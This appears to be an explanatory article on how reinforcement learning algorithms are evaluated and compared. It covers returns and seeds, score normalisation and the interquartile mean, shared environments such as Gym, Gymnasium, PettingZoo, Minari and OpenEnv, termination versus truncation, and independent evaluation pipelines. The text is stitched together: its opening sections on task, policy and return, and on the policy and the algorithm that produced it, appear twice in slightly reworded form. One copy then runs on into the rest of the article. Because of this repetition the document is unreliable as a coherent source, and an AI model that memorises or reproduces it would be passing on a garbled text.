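# Standardised evaluation and shared environments for comparing reinforcement learning algorithms

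## What is being compared when two reinforcement learning algorithms are compared

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Researchers have used it to play video games and to steer balloons through the stratosphere. A paper that proposes a new algorithm usually supports it by showing that it scores higher than older ones on a set of standard tasks. In *Position*, Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) surveyed the reinforcement learning papers at NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine learning conference, and found that 91% of the empirical ones evaluated performance.

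Reinforcement learning scores are hard to compare across papers. One team may have trained for longer than another, used a different version of the same game, tried more settings before picking the one it reported, or repeated the experiment thirty times rather than three. Standardised evaluation is meant to set these conditions in advance through shared tasks, common software, written scoring rules, and competitions in which an organiser runs the test. Whether it succeeds depends on what a score measures.

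### Task, policy and return

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023), a long guide to running experiments, uses a small grid maze as an example. The agent is the program that acts and learns, and the environment is the simulated maze. After each action, the environment returns an observation, which here is the agent's new position, and a reward, which is 1 when the agent reaches the goal and 0 at every other step.

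The standard mathematical description of such a task is the Markov decision process. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) defines it by five components: a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over start states, a reward function, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state for a given state and action. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. Changing any of the five components changes the task, even if its name stays the same.

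An episode runs from a start state until the agent reaches an end state or a step limit cuts it off. The return is the sum of the rewards in the episode, often with later rewards discounted:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. In the maze γ is 0.99, so an agent that reaches the goal in 16 steps earns 0.99 to the power 15, about 0.86, and one that wanders for 200 steps earns about 0.14. The discount factor used for scoring need not be the one used for learning. On Atari games, as Castro points out, most agents learn to maximise a discounted return while papers report the undiscounted total, and Castro asks authors to state both.

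A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions, usually a neural network that gives each action a probability in each state. Its performance is its expected return, averaged over the start states and all the randomness in the policy and the environment. Experimenters can't calculate that average exactly except in small tasks, so they run the policy for a number of episodes and take the mean return.

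### The policy and the algorithm that produced it

Castro defines an algorithm as a process that receives a decision process to interact with and produces a policy. Its hyperparameters are settings, such as the learning rate, that someone must choose before training begins. A run is one complete training. The seed is the number that fixes the run's random choices, including the network's initial weights. Even with a fixed seed, a run is not always repeatable, because some computations on graphics processors vary between executions.

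Patterson and colleagues use the analogy of an animal laboratory, in which a single agent is like a single rat in a maze. An algorithm with every hyperparameter set, which they call fully specified, is like a subspecies because it produces many agents that resemble one another without being identical. Testing one agent is therefore not enough to judge the algorithm. An algorithm with its hyperparameters left open is like a whole species.

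Papers often conflate the question of which trained policy scores higher with the question of which algorithm learns better. Suppose that, in ten runs on a maze, algorithm X produces three policies with a return of 0.86 and seven that never find the goal, while algorithm Y produces ten policies with a return of 0.80. X produced the best policy, but anyone about to train once on a similar maze should use Y, because its average return is 0.80 against roughly 0.26 for X. Someone who needs only one policy, and can train ten and keep the best, may reasonably prefer X.

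Agents trained with the same algorithm can perform very differently. Patterson and colleagues used DQN (deep Q-network) to train 1,000 agents on Mountain Car, a task in which a weak car must rock its way out of a valley and loses a point at every step. Most agents ended with a return near −450, and a smaller group ended near −250. The mean, about −425, describes neither group well.

An experimenter who wants to compare how agents learn can either count the reward an agent collects during training, or pause training now and then, freeze the policy, and test it separately. Only the first method reflects the reward an agent loses by exploring. The two methods produce similar-looking learning curves, but Patterson and colleagues warn that the curves measure fundamentally different things.

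A single training run also produces thousands of policies, and later ones are not always better. In *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026) studied three rules for choosing which policy counts as the result: the last one, the one that looked best on the training episodes, or the one that did best in separate validation episodes. They ran PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization, a widely used algorithm) on seven simulated control tasks with 30 seeds each, and estimated the true return of every policy from 500 start states. Validation picked the better policy in about 66% of its comparisons with the other two rules. Where performance had fallen far below its earlier peak, the policy chosen by validation beat the last one every time. I think the other two rules are still defensible, because all three usually recovered more than three quarters of the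 available improvement, and validation required extra interaction with the environment.

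## What is being compared when two reinforcement learning algorithms are compared

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Researchers have used it to play video games and to steer balloons through the stratosphere. A paper that proposes a new reinforcement learning algorithm usually defends it by showing that it scores higher than older ones on a set of standard tasks. In *Position*, Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) surveyed the reinforcement learning papers at NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine learning conference, and found that 91% of the empirical papers evaluated performance.

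Scores for reinforcement learning algorithms are hard to compare across papers. One team may have trained for longer than another, used a different version of the same game, tried more settings before picking the one it reported, or repeated the experiment thirty times rather than three. Standardised evaluation is an attempt to fix these conditions in advance through shared tasks, common software, written scoring rules, and competitions in which an organiser runs the test. Whether it succeeds depends on what a score measures.

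### Task, policy and return

Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) use a small grid maze in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, a long guide to running experiments. The agent is the program that acts and learns, and the environment is the simulated maze. After each action, the environment returns an observation (here, the agent's new position) and a reward, which is 1 when the agent reaches the goal and 0 at every other step.

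The standard mathematical description of such a task is the Markov decision process. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) defines it by five components: a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over start states, a reward function, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state for a given state and action. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. Changing any of the five components changes the task, even if its name stays the same.

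An episode runs from a start state until the agent reaches an end state or a step limit cuts it off. The return is the sum of the rewards in the episode, often with later rewards discounted:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. In the maze γ is 0.99, so an agent that reaches the goal in 16 steps earns 0.99 to the power 15, about 0.86, and one that wanders for 200 steps earns about 0.14. The discount factor in the scoring rule need not match the one in the learning algorithm. On Atari games, as Castro points out, most agents learn to maximise a discounted return while papers report the undiscounted total. Castro asks authors to state both.

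A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose actions, usually a neural network that gives each action a probability in each state. Its performance is its expected return, averaged over the start states and all the randomness in the policy and the environment. Experimenters can rarely calculate that average exactly, so they run the policy for a number of episodes and average the returns.

### The policy and the algorithm that produced it

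Castro defines an algorithm as a process that receives a decision process to interact with and produces a policy. Its hyperparameters are settings, such as the learning rate, that someone must choose before training begins. A run is one complete training of the algorithm. The seed is a number that fixes the run's random choices, such as the network's initial weights. Using the same seed does not always make a run repeatable, because some computations on graphics processors vary from one execution to the next.

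Patterson and colleagues draw an analogy with an animal laboratory. A single agent is like a single rat in a maze. An algorithm with every hyperparameter set, which they call fully specified, is like a subspecies, because it produces many similar but not identical individuals. An algorithm with its hyperparameters left open is like a whole species. One agent is therefore not enough to judge a fully specified algorithm, just as one rat is not enough to judge a subspecies.

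Papers often conflate the question of which trained policy scores higher with the question of which algorithm learns better. Suppose that, in ten runs on a maze, algorithm X produces three policies with a return of 0.86 and seven that never find the goal, while algorithm Y produces ten policies with a return of 0.80. X produced the best policies, but Y is the better choice for someone who will train only once on a similar maze, because its average return is 0.80 against roughly 0.26 for X. Someone who needs a single controller and can train ten and keep the best may reasonably prefer X.

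Patterson and colleagues trained 1,000 deep Q-network (DQN) agents on Mountain Car, a task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. Most agents ended with a return near −450, and a smaller group ended near −250. The mean, about −425, describes neither group well.

An experimenter studying how an agent learns can either count the reward it collects during training, or pause training at intervals, freeze the policy, and test it separately. Only the first method penalises the agent for reward it loses while exploring. The two methods can produce similar-looking learning curves, but Patterson and colleagues warn that the curves measure very different things.

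A single run also produces many policies, because training keeps changing the policy, and not always for the better. Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, studied three rules for choosing which policy counts as the result: the last one, the one that looked best on the training episodes, or the one that did best in separate validation episodes. They ran PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization, a widely used algorithm) on seven simulated control tasks with 30 seeds each, and estimated the true return of every policy from 500 start states. Validation picked the better policy in about 66% of its comparisons with the other two rules, and it beat the last policy every time where performance had fallen far below its earlier peak. The typical gap was modest, though, and all three rules usually recovered more than three quarters of the distance between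 the worst and the best policy of the run. Validation also needed extra interaction with the environment.

### From many runs to one number

A comparison over several tasks reduces the results of all runs on all tasks to one number per algorithm. The first step is to give each run a score, and current papers do this differently. *ANO* (2026) averages results over the last 2% of training, *SACHI* (2026) over the last 5%, and *R2R2* (2026) over the last ten of 50 checkpoints. *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026) takes the maximum evaluation return within each run. Because evaluation returns are noisy, the maximum favours lucky measurements and tends to be higher than an average from the end of the same run.

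The evaluation protocol can decide which algorithm appears better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) re-examined algorithms on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games with only two to three hours of play in each. CURL had appeared better than an older algorithm, DER, but CURL's published results came from a protocol that used maximum scores. Under the same protocol, DER scored far above those results.

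The second step puts the tasks on a common scale. Scores in Pong run from −21 to 21 and in Chopper Command from 0 to 999,900, as *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration* (2022) notes, so Chopper Command would swamp Pong in any raw average. The usual remedy is a normalised score:

normalised score = (score − lower reference) / (upper reference − lower reference)

Normalised scores for Atari games commonly use random play as the lower reference and an average human as the upper one. *Atari-5* (2022) lists these as 1.72 and 30.5 for Breakout, and 719.1 and 47,388.7 for Asteroids. A normalised score of 0.5 therefore means about 16 points in Breakout and about 24,000 in Asteroids. In Double Dunk the references are −18.55 and −16.4, only about two points apart, so an agent that ties with its opponent gets a normalised score of 8.6.

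Normalising scores makes it possible to average them across games, but it can also reverse the ranking of the algorithms. For example, two games might have upper reference scores of 100 and 2,000 and, for simplicity, lower reference scores of zero.

| | Game 1 | Game 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, raw score | 300 | 1,000 | 650 |
| B, raw score | 100 | 1,500 | 800 |
| A, divided by reference | 3.0 | 0.5 | 1.75 |
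| B, divided by reference | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.875 |

A leads by 200 points in the first game and B leads by 500 in the second, so B wins on raw scores. After normalisation A wins by a factor of two, though neither algorithm played differently. Dividing each lead by its game's reference puts A ahead whenever the second reference is more than 2.5 times the first. Subtracting a lower reference would shift both algorithms equally, so when comparing means, only the distance between the lower and upper references in each game matters, and this distance acts as a hidden weight on the game. Jordan, Chandak and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, call this a critical flaw when the reference is another algorithm's score, because choosing a different reference algorithm can change the ranking.

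No reference score for normalising results is neutral. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) tried several in *The Arcade Learning Environment*, the paper that introduced the Atari test bed. Dividing by the score of random play failed in Freeway, where random play earns almost nothing, so modest scores of 10 to 20 turned into thousands. Using the best and worst of the compared algorithms kept every score between 0 and 1, but gave a 1.0 in Venture to an agent that played far worse than a human. Current papers still use different references, which makes their normalised scores hard to compare. *ANO* normalises robot-control scores by those of an established algorithm, TD3, while *SACHI* uses the best and worst of the baselines in its own experiment.

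The last step combines the normalised scores by averaging them within each task, then taking the mean or median of those averages across tasks. A single game can dominate the mean. In the experiments of Bellemare and colleagues, one method looked dramatically superior entirely because of Zaxxon. The median can be too insensitive, since an algorithm could score zero on nearly half the tasks without changing its median.

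Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean (IQM), which pools the scores of all runs on all tasks, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. Suppose an algorithm has two runs on each of four games, with normalised scores of 0.4 and 0.4, 0.0 and 2.0, 0.6 and 0.8, and 3.0 and 9.0. The mean is 2.03 and the median of the four game averages is 0.85. The IQM is 0.95, the average of the four scores left after dropping 0.0, one of the 0.4s, 3.0 and 9.0.

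That result excludes the fourth game entirely. *Performance Asymmetry in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) objects that, because runs on the same game resemble one another, the IQM tends to remove whole games when one might expect it to remove odd seeds, so progress on the hardest games doesn't count. According to Patterson and colleagues, this was partly intended, because some Atari games are nearly trivial and others nearly impossible, and both distort an average. They are more worried about using the IQM on a single task. Some of their DQN agents learned to jump off a cliff in every episode, and trimming those runs would hide a real defect in the algorithm.

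The choice of summary statistic can also change the rankings. In *SUN* (2026), a paper on exploration, one variant of the method ranked second by interquartile mean and fifth by median on the same runs.

### Three senses of a fair comparison

When researchers call a comparison fair they may mean any of three things.

A comparison of two reinforcement learning algorithms assumes, among other things, that both faced the same task and the same scoring. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), Machado, Bellemare and colleagues complained that papers on Atari used many distinct protocols without carefully distinguishing them, which made direct comparison "difficult or misleading". Differences in the task can be hard to notice. In *NFQ2.0* (2025), a study of balancing a pole on a moving cart, each evaluation began wherever training had left the cart. Updates took longer as training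 went on, so the free-swinging pole lost more of its energy during them, and later policies probably faced a harder start than earlier ones.

A comparison also assumes that both algorithms had the same resources: data, computation and tuning. Whether they had equal data depends on how it is counted. Patterson and colleagues imagine one agent that explores for 9,999 steps in its first episode and another that finds the goal in 100. The explorer may look like the faster learner if data is counted in episodes, but that advantage may disappear if it is counted in steps. For tuning, they ask at a minimum that researchers try the same number of hyperparameter settings for every algorithm. They compared a tuned agent with a freely available DQN whose settings came from a different task, and the tuned agent seemed much better until they retuned DQN as well. Methods can also be treated equally without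 receiving the same amount of training. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026), which compares methods that learn from recorded data, gives some methods 50 passes through the data and another method 300, based on trials to find where rewards level off. This gives the methods an equal chance to finish learning, but they use different amounts of computation.

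The third meaning is that the result holds beyond the tasks and seeds tried. Whether it holds for other seeds is a statistical question, so careful researchers report confidence intervals with their scores. It is harder to show that it holds for other tasks. Castro compared DQN with Rainbow, a later algorithm that builds on it, on different subsets of Atari games and found that the ranking can change dramatically with the subset.

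A comparison can be fair in one of these senses and unfair in another. Two algorithms tuned equally on every task have had the same resources, but the winner may be the one that depends most on tuning. Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, found signs of this among variants of PPO. As an extreme case, Jordan and colleagues imagine an algorithm that treats every parameter of the policy as a hyperparameter. Tuning alone could then find the optimal policy, and the algorithm would get a perfect score without learning anything. They would rather ask which algorithms do well across many environments with little or no tuning for each. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tests something similar by looking for a single setting that works across a set of environments.

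Patterson and colleagues doubt that any such test can show that one algorithm is better in general. Nobody has defined the set of problems that "in general" covers, and a handful of benchmark tasks is a small and biased sample of it.

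## Shared environments and the interfaces that connect agents to them

To compare two algorithms on the same task, researchers need an implementation of the task that works with both. For a long time, each laboratory wrote its own. Tanner and White (2009), in *RL-Glue*, reported that researchers built agents and environments in incompatible software and sometimes could not reproduce one another's experiments. A supervised learning benchmark can be a file of labelled examples, but a reinforcement learning environment has to respond to the agent's actions. Researchers must therefore share a running program with an interface that lets other people's agents exchange data with it.

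### From private code to a common interface

RL-Glue is a protocol for connecting agents to environments. Tanner, White and Sutton (2009) trace it to RL-Interface, a 1996 project by Rich Sutton and Juan Carlos Santamaria. RL-Glue splits an experiment into four programs: the agent, the environment, an experiment program that directs the run and measures performance, and a glue program that carries messages between agent and environment. Because the messages can travel over network sockets, an agent in Python can work with an environment in C++. An annual competition used the protocol, and its organisers put their environments and sample agents into a public library.

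*The Arcade Learning Environment* supplied dozens of tasks at once by connecting agents to an emulator of the Atari 2600 console. The games' designers wrote them for human players, so no researcher could have shaped them to suit an algorithm. Supporting a game mostly means writing code to turn score changes into rewards and detect the end of play. Every game has the same 18 joystick actions and the same screen size. The software can also end a game after a set number of frames, which is necessary in Tennis because an agent can otherwise prolong the game forever by never serving.

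OpenAI Gym combined a common interface with a growing collection of tasks, including Atari games, Go and simulated robots. In *OpenAI Gym*, Brockman, Cheung and colleagues (2016) defined an interface for the environment but deliberately not for the agent, since some agents learn after every step and others collect a batch of experience first. Gym also has no counterpart to RL-Glue's experiment program. OpenAI ran a website where users posted scores with a write-up and a link to their code, and Brockman and colleagues hoped it would be used for peer review rather than as a contest. They knew that this was a weaker check than is possible in supervised learning, where an organiser can hide the answers to a test set. Gym's users tuned their algorithms on the same tasks that produced their scores, so only someone who read the code could judge whether they had overfitted.

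Gym required little of its users, which probably helped it spread. *PettingZoo* (Terry, Black and colleagues, 2020) reports that 669 installable Python packages depended on it. The notice that now replaces the *Gym Documentation* describes Gym as unmaintained since 2022 and directs users to its successor, Gymnasium. The Farama Foundation (2022), a nonprofit set up to house shared reinforcement learning software, maintains Gymnasium.

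### How an agent and a Gymnasium environment interact

*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) defines an environment mainly by two functions, `reset` and `step`, and two descriptions, the observation space and the action space. For example, in CartPole, a common first exercise, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright.

```
observation, info = env.reset(seed=7)
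finished = False
while not finished:
    action = policy(observation)
    observation, reward, terminated, truncated, info = env.step(action)
    finished = terminated or truncated
```

`reset` draws a start state and returns the first observation, which here is four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. `step`, the only call that moves the simulation forward, carries out one action and returns five items: the new observation, the reward (1 for every step the pole stays up), two flags that indicate whether and why the episode has ended, and a dictionary of extra information.

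In Markov decision process terms, `reset` samples from the distribution over start states, and `step` combines the transition and reward functions. The agent receives an observation, which may leave out part of the state. Planning methods often need these components separately, so Gymnasium also offers a functional form of environment with one function each for the start state, transition, observation, reward and end of episode.

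The observation space and action space define which observations and actions are valid. CartPole's action space is `Discrete` with two values, and its observation space is a `Box`, an array of real numbers. In a task where a robot hand opens a door, the observation is a `Box` of 39 numbers and the action is a `Box` of 28 numbers between −1 and 1. Composite spaces combine simple ones into dictionaries, sequences or graphs. A training program can read these descriptions and size its neural network to match, so the same code can train on either CartPole or the door task.

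Training often takes millions of steps, so researchers run many copies of an environment together. Gymnasium's vector environments accept a batch of actions and return a batch of observations. The copies can take turns in one process or each run in their own. Towers and colleagues found that separate processes slowed CartPole down, because starting and coordinating them took longer than the simple simulation itself. On the more complex Lunar Lander, separate processes were faster on a laptop with 128 GB of memory but slower on Google Colab, a hosted service with weaker hardware.

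When environments run in a batch, one copy may finish its episode while the others are still running. Towers (2025), in *Deep Dive*, describes three ways to handle this. The software can reset the finished copy within the same call to `step`, reset it on the next call, or leave the reset to the user. With a next-call reset, one call per episode returns only the opening observation of a new episode. Training code must discard that call's data, or the agent will learn from a transition that never happened. Gymnasium used same-call resets before version 1.0, switched to next-call resets in 1.0, and has supported all three methods since 1.1. Programmers have to write their training code for one of them. Next-call resets also reduce the experience an agent gets from a fixed number of calls. If episodes last 20 steps, each one takes 21 calls, so the agent gets about 5% less experience.

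### Version numbers

Gymnasium keeps a registry in which each environment has a name and a version number, sometimes preceded by a namespace, as in `ALE/Pong-v5`. By convention, the number increases whenever the environment's behaviour changes. Brockman and colleagues introduced this rule in Gym because results from before and after a change are not comparable. For example, CartPole episodes stop after 200 steps in version 0 and 500 in version 1, so a perfect score in version 0 would be mediocre in version 1.

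The convention is still in use. According to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes*, the maintainers raised Taxi, a small grid task, to version 4 in April 2026 after finding that its rainy-weather option did not behave as documented.

A version number helps only if people can still run that version. Versions 2 and 3 of the simulated robot tasks depend on mujoco-py, an unmaintained package that connects Python to the MuJoCo physics simulator. In June 2025 the maintainers moved those versions out of Gymnasium into a separate robotics package because the dependency was hindering support for newer releases of Python. Anyone adding a new algorithm to an old table of Humanoid-v3 scores now has to install the separate package and mujoco-py, or rerun every baseline on a newer version.

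Environment version numbers also leave out some changes that affect learning. A wrapper is code that sits between agent and environment and alters what passes between them. Until April 2026, the wrapper that rescales rewards worked differently in vector environments than in single ones. The fix changed the rewards that some agents learn from, but no environment's version number records it.

### Termination and truncation

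`step` returns two flags that distinguish two reasons for an episode to end. Termination means that the agent has reached a state that ends the task, such as a goal or a fall. Truncation means that the task could have continued but something outside it, usually a time limit, stopped the episode. Towers and colleagues give the example of a car race over a fixed number of laps. If the finish terminates the episode, the agent should drive as fast as possible, even if the car would have crashed just beyond the line. If the finish only truncates the episode, the agent should drive as though the race continued, which is safer but earns somewhat less reward within those laps.

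The distinction matters because most algorithms learn to estimate the value of a state, meaning the discounted reward still to come from it. After each step they move the estimate towards a target built from the reward r and the estimated value V(s′) of the next state:

target = r, if the episode terminated

target = r + γV(s′), otherwise, including after truncation

Using one estimate to improve another in this way is called bootstrapping. After termination there is no more reward to collect, so the value of the last state is zero, but after truncation the algorithm has to estimate that value because more reward would have followed.

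A simulated robot walks steadily, earns 1 per step and never falls. With γ = 0.99, the true value of its state is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. If a time limit stops the walk, the correct target is still 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100, but code that treats the time limit as a fall uses a target of 1. The robot's observations do not include a clock, so the algorithm receives both targets for what looks like the same state. If we assume for simplicity that every moment of the walk looks alike and that one step in T hits the limit, the estimate settles where V = 1 + 0.99(1 − 1/T)V. This gives about 91 for a limit of 1,000 steps and about 34 for a limit of 50.

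Gym originally returned a single flag, `done`, whether an episode had terminated or been truncated, and put the reason in the dictionary of extra information, where many programmers missed it. *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, a Farama Foundation post about the later change to this interface, reports that only one of the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial" in July 2022 handled the two cases correctly.

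Experiments suggest that this mistake can change a study's conclusions. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) reproduced Zhang and Sutton's finding that agents learn much worse when they keep a large store of past experience to relearn from. They used the same grid maze and 30 seeds. When they bootstrapped at the time limit, the size of the store made almost no difference, so the apparent weakness of the learning method was largely an error in handling the time limit. For simulated robots, *Learning to Locomote* (2020) found that treating time limits as non-terminal improved results significantly, notably on Ant and HalfCheetah, and that papers often left this choice undocumented. Two papers could therefore report different HalfCheetah scores for the same algorithm because of a choice that neither documents.

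Some time limits are part of the task. In a task with a fixed duration, running out of time is a termination, and the agent needs to observe how much time is left. Pardo and colleagues trained two kinds of agent on Hopper, a one-legged robot rewarded for moving forward. An agent that could see the remaining time learned to throw itself forward at the end. An agent that bootstrapped at the time limit trained on episodes of only a few hundred steps, yet learned to hop for at least a million steps, about two hours of simulated time. A benchmark that adds up reward over a fixed number of steps favours the first agent, although most people who want a hopping robot would prefer the second because it stays up.

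Gym's maintainers made separate flags for termination and truncation the default in version 0.26, which the Farama Foundation's *Gym Release Notes* date to September 2022. They could have kept `done` and hidden the extra information inside it, but old code would then have stayed wrong without raising an error. The change they chose breaks old code, so its owner has to look at it. Programmers can still ignore the flags, however. Towers notes that a programmer using same-call resets may skip bootstrapping at truncation for simplicity and accept the error in the values.

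### Several agents and recorded data

Gym's interface is designed for a single agent. The usual extension to several agents collects an action from each and applies all the actions at once. Terry and colleagues found this awkward for chess, where the idle player must submit a dummy action, and for games in which agents die partway through. It can also cause bugs. For example, when two agents try to enter the same square, the code may process one agent's move first. The other agent's move is then based on an outdated observation, and the result depends on the order in which the code lists the agents.

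PettingZoo, a library for multi-agent tasks by Terry and colleagues, has agents act in turn, each with a new observation. Terry and colleagues prove that every game in which agents act simultaneously has an equivalent in which they act in turn, and vice versa, so the design does not limit which games people can write.

They also describe an error in *pursuit*, a popular grid game in which eight pursuers try to surround moving targets. The targets moved after the pursuers but before the code checked for captures, so the pursuers missed captures they should have made. Swapping two lines of code raised the expected reward of the learned policy by up to 22%, which would be a good result for a new algorithm.

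In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed dataset and never acts in the environment during training, so researchers need shared datasets to compare algorithms. When the Farama Foundation launched Minari, a standard format and library for such datasets, the existing collections each had their own interface, according to its *Announcing Minari* (2023). A Minari dataset has a versioned name, such as `D4RL/door/human-v2`, and can record which algorithm chose the actions and where to find the code that generated the data. According to the foundation's *Basic Usage* guide, users can also rebuild the original environment from the dataset, and some datasets specify a different environment for evaluation.

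For an offline algorithm, the dataset is as much a part of the task as the simulator. The door-opening task has one dataset of 25 human episodes and another of 5,000 expert episodes, so "results on the door task" could refer to either. Minari also makes it easy to filter a dataset, and the guide's example reduces the 25 human episodes to 18 by keeping only those with a high average reward. An algorithm trained on those 18 has a different task from one trained on all 25, but readers will only know this if researchers report the filter.

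### What the interface leaves to the experimenter

A common interface defines how an agent sends actions, how it receives observations and rewards, and how the environment signals the end of an episode. Running the environment on another machine behind the same interface does not seem to harm learning. La, Muralidhara and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Distributed Environment*, trained three algorithms on three Gym tasks, with the environment running locally and remotely, and saw the same learning trends, though with only five seeds per algorithm.

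Wrappers are a larger source of differences. Gymnasium includes wrappers that clip rewards, normalise observations, repeat an action for several steps or occasionally force the agent to repeat its previous action. Experimenters can stack these wrappers, and the agent learns in the resulting environment, but the version number in the paper refers only to the unwrapped one. If one team repeats each action for four steps, a million decisions take four million simulation steps. Another team that trains for "a million steps" without the wrapper uses a quarter as much simulated experience.

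The interface also does not set the training time, the metric to report or the amount of tuning allowed. Brockman and colleagues wanted users to care about learning speed as well as final performance, because enough computation can raise the final score of almost any method. They suggested counting the episodes an agent needs to pass a threshold, perhaps 90% of what a very heavily trained agent achieves. They admitted that the thresholds were ad hoc, and their software could not make users report this measure.

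### Environments for training language models

Developers now also use reinforcement learning to train language models that act as agents, for instance by writing code in a terminal or browsing the web. The environment might be the terminal or the browser, usually isolated so that the model's code can't do damage. Developers have borrowed Gym's interface for this work, but they had not settled on a single standard by mid-2026. *The ultimate guide to RL environments*, last updated in May 2026, profiles six frameworks: OpenEnv, the Open Reward Standard, NeMo Gym, Verifiers, SkyRL Gym and GEM.

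OpenEnv is the broadest attempt at a common layer. Meta's PyTorch team started it with Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets (Hugging Face, *Building the Open Agent Ecosystem Together*). A committee of companies took it over in June 2026, according to Hugging Face's *The Open Source Community is backing OpenEnv for Agentic RL* (2026). An OpenEnv environment offers `reset` and `step`, as in Gymnasium, and adds `state`. It runs in a container, which packages a program with everything it needs to run, and communicates with the training program over standard web protocols.

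There are some signs of convergence. The committee includes Prime Intellect, which makes Verifiers, and Nvidia, which makes NeMo Gym. Hugging Face also presents OpenEnv as a layer underneath libraries such as Verifiers rather than a rival. However, a benchmark needs stable interfaces, and in August 2026 Hugging Face's documentation, *OpenEnv*, still described the project as experimental and warned that its interfaces might change.

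OpenEnv also standardises less than Gymnasium. In Gymnasium the reward function is part of the environment, so changing it should raise the version number. The OpenEnv committee has decided not to prescribe how rewards are defined, and plans to let users define them in any library they prefer. Two teams could then train in the same coding environment but be working on different tasks by Castro's definition, for example if one rewards only passing tests and the other also penalises long answers.

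The harness also complicates comparisons between language-model agents. It is the program that gives a model its tools and returns the results, such as Claude Code or Codex. Hugging Face points out that leading companies train their models to use their own harnesses. If two such models, each in its own harness, get different scores in the same environment, the harnesses may account for part of the gap. Running both models in the same harness would favour whichever had trained with it.

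## Pipelines that separate evaluation from training

Gymnasium standardises the environment, but researchers still write the loop that runs an agent and computes its score, often inside their training code. *Reproducibility in Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2018), by Ahmed, Cianflone, Khimya Khetarpal, Joelle Pineau and colleagues, proposed that someone else write this loop. The paper called for an evaluation pipeline that works on any trained agent and is independent of its training code.

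### An agent with one function

Ahmed and colleagues list several reasons why comparisons are unfair, some of which arise during training. Laboratories have different amounts of computing power. They collect different numbers of rollouts (stretches of experience gathered with the current policy) before each update, which can skew the learning curves. Software libraries have quirks that affect performance, and an algorithm's code may differ from its published description.

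Other problems arise in evaluation. Some papers report a game score and others a discounted return. Some report only their best seeds, or omit whether the policy was stochastic, meaning that it sampled its actions from a probability distribution. Start states can also differ, and other laboratories may not have access to the original test conditions. For example, *ChainerRL* (2019), which describes a library of reinforcement learning algorithms, reports that the original scores of the A3C algorithm relied on demonstrations that are not public, so nobody can accurately compare a new implementation with them.

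The pipeline deals with the evaluation problems. Researchers train an agent however they like and then give it a function, `act`, that takes an observation and returns an action. The function works the same way whatever framework the agent uses. The environment's authors or a third party specify the evaluation, including the metric and the number and values of the seeds. Researchers also release their hyperparameters so that others can repeat the training. In outline, the evaluator runs this:

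```
agent = load(submission)
returns = []
for seed in evaluation_seeds:
    observation, info = env.reset(seed=seed)
    total, finished = 0, False
    while not finished:
        action = agent.act(observation)
        observation, reward, terminated, truncated, info = env.step(action)
        total = total + reward
        finished = terminated or truncated
    returns.append(total)
report(mean(returns))
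```

Suppose a team has trained a DQN agent on CartPole. Its `act` function feeds the four numbers of each observation into the network and returns 0 for left or 1 for right. The evaluator tests the agent on 100 seeds. The agent keeps the pole up for the full 500 steps on 90 of them and drops it after 200 steps on the other ten, so its average score is 470. A second team submits a PPO agent, which is tested from the same 100 start states and scored the same way. Because the evaluator runs the tests, neither team can leave out its ten worst seeds. The PPO team still chooses whether `act` samples from the network's probabilities or always takes the most probable action, but anyone with the submitted code can check which it chose.

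Even a loop this short is easy to get wrong. *Evaluation*, a guide to testing agents trained with curriculum learning, warns that running episodes in parallel can bias results towards short ones. For example, a CartPole agent that falls after 50 steps half the time and lasts 500 steps otherwise has a true average of 275. If the evaluator runs 20 copies of the environment and averages the first ten episodes to finish, nearly all ten will be short and the score will be close to 50. Giving each copy a fixed number of episodes solves the problem. In a shared pipeline, a bug like this makes everyone's scores wrong until someone fixes it, but one fix works for everyone.

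The Farama Foundation provides similar evaluation functions for Meta-World, a suite of simulated robot-arm tasks. They accept an agent written in any framework, as long as it follows a set protocol. Users must test the agent on every combination of task and goal. The documentation only suggests how many evaluations to run, however, so two papers may still average over different numbers of episodes.

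### What the evaluator cannot see

Two agents that score 470 may have had very different training. One team might have trained for 50,000 steps with default settings, and the other for 50 million steps with the best of 200 settings. The evaluator receives only the finished agents. Released hyperparameters would let someone repeat the final run, but they don't show how many other settings the team tried first. Jordan and colleagues want an evaluation to measure how difficult an algorithm is to use, and a finished agent contains almost no information about that.

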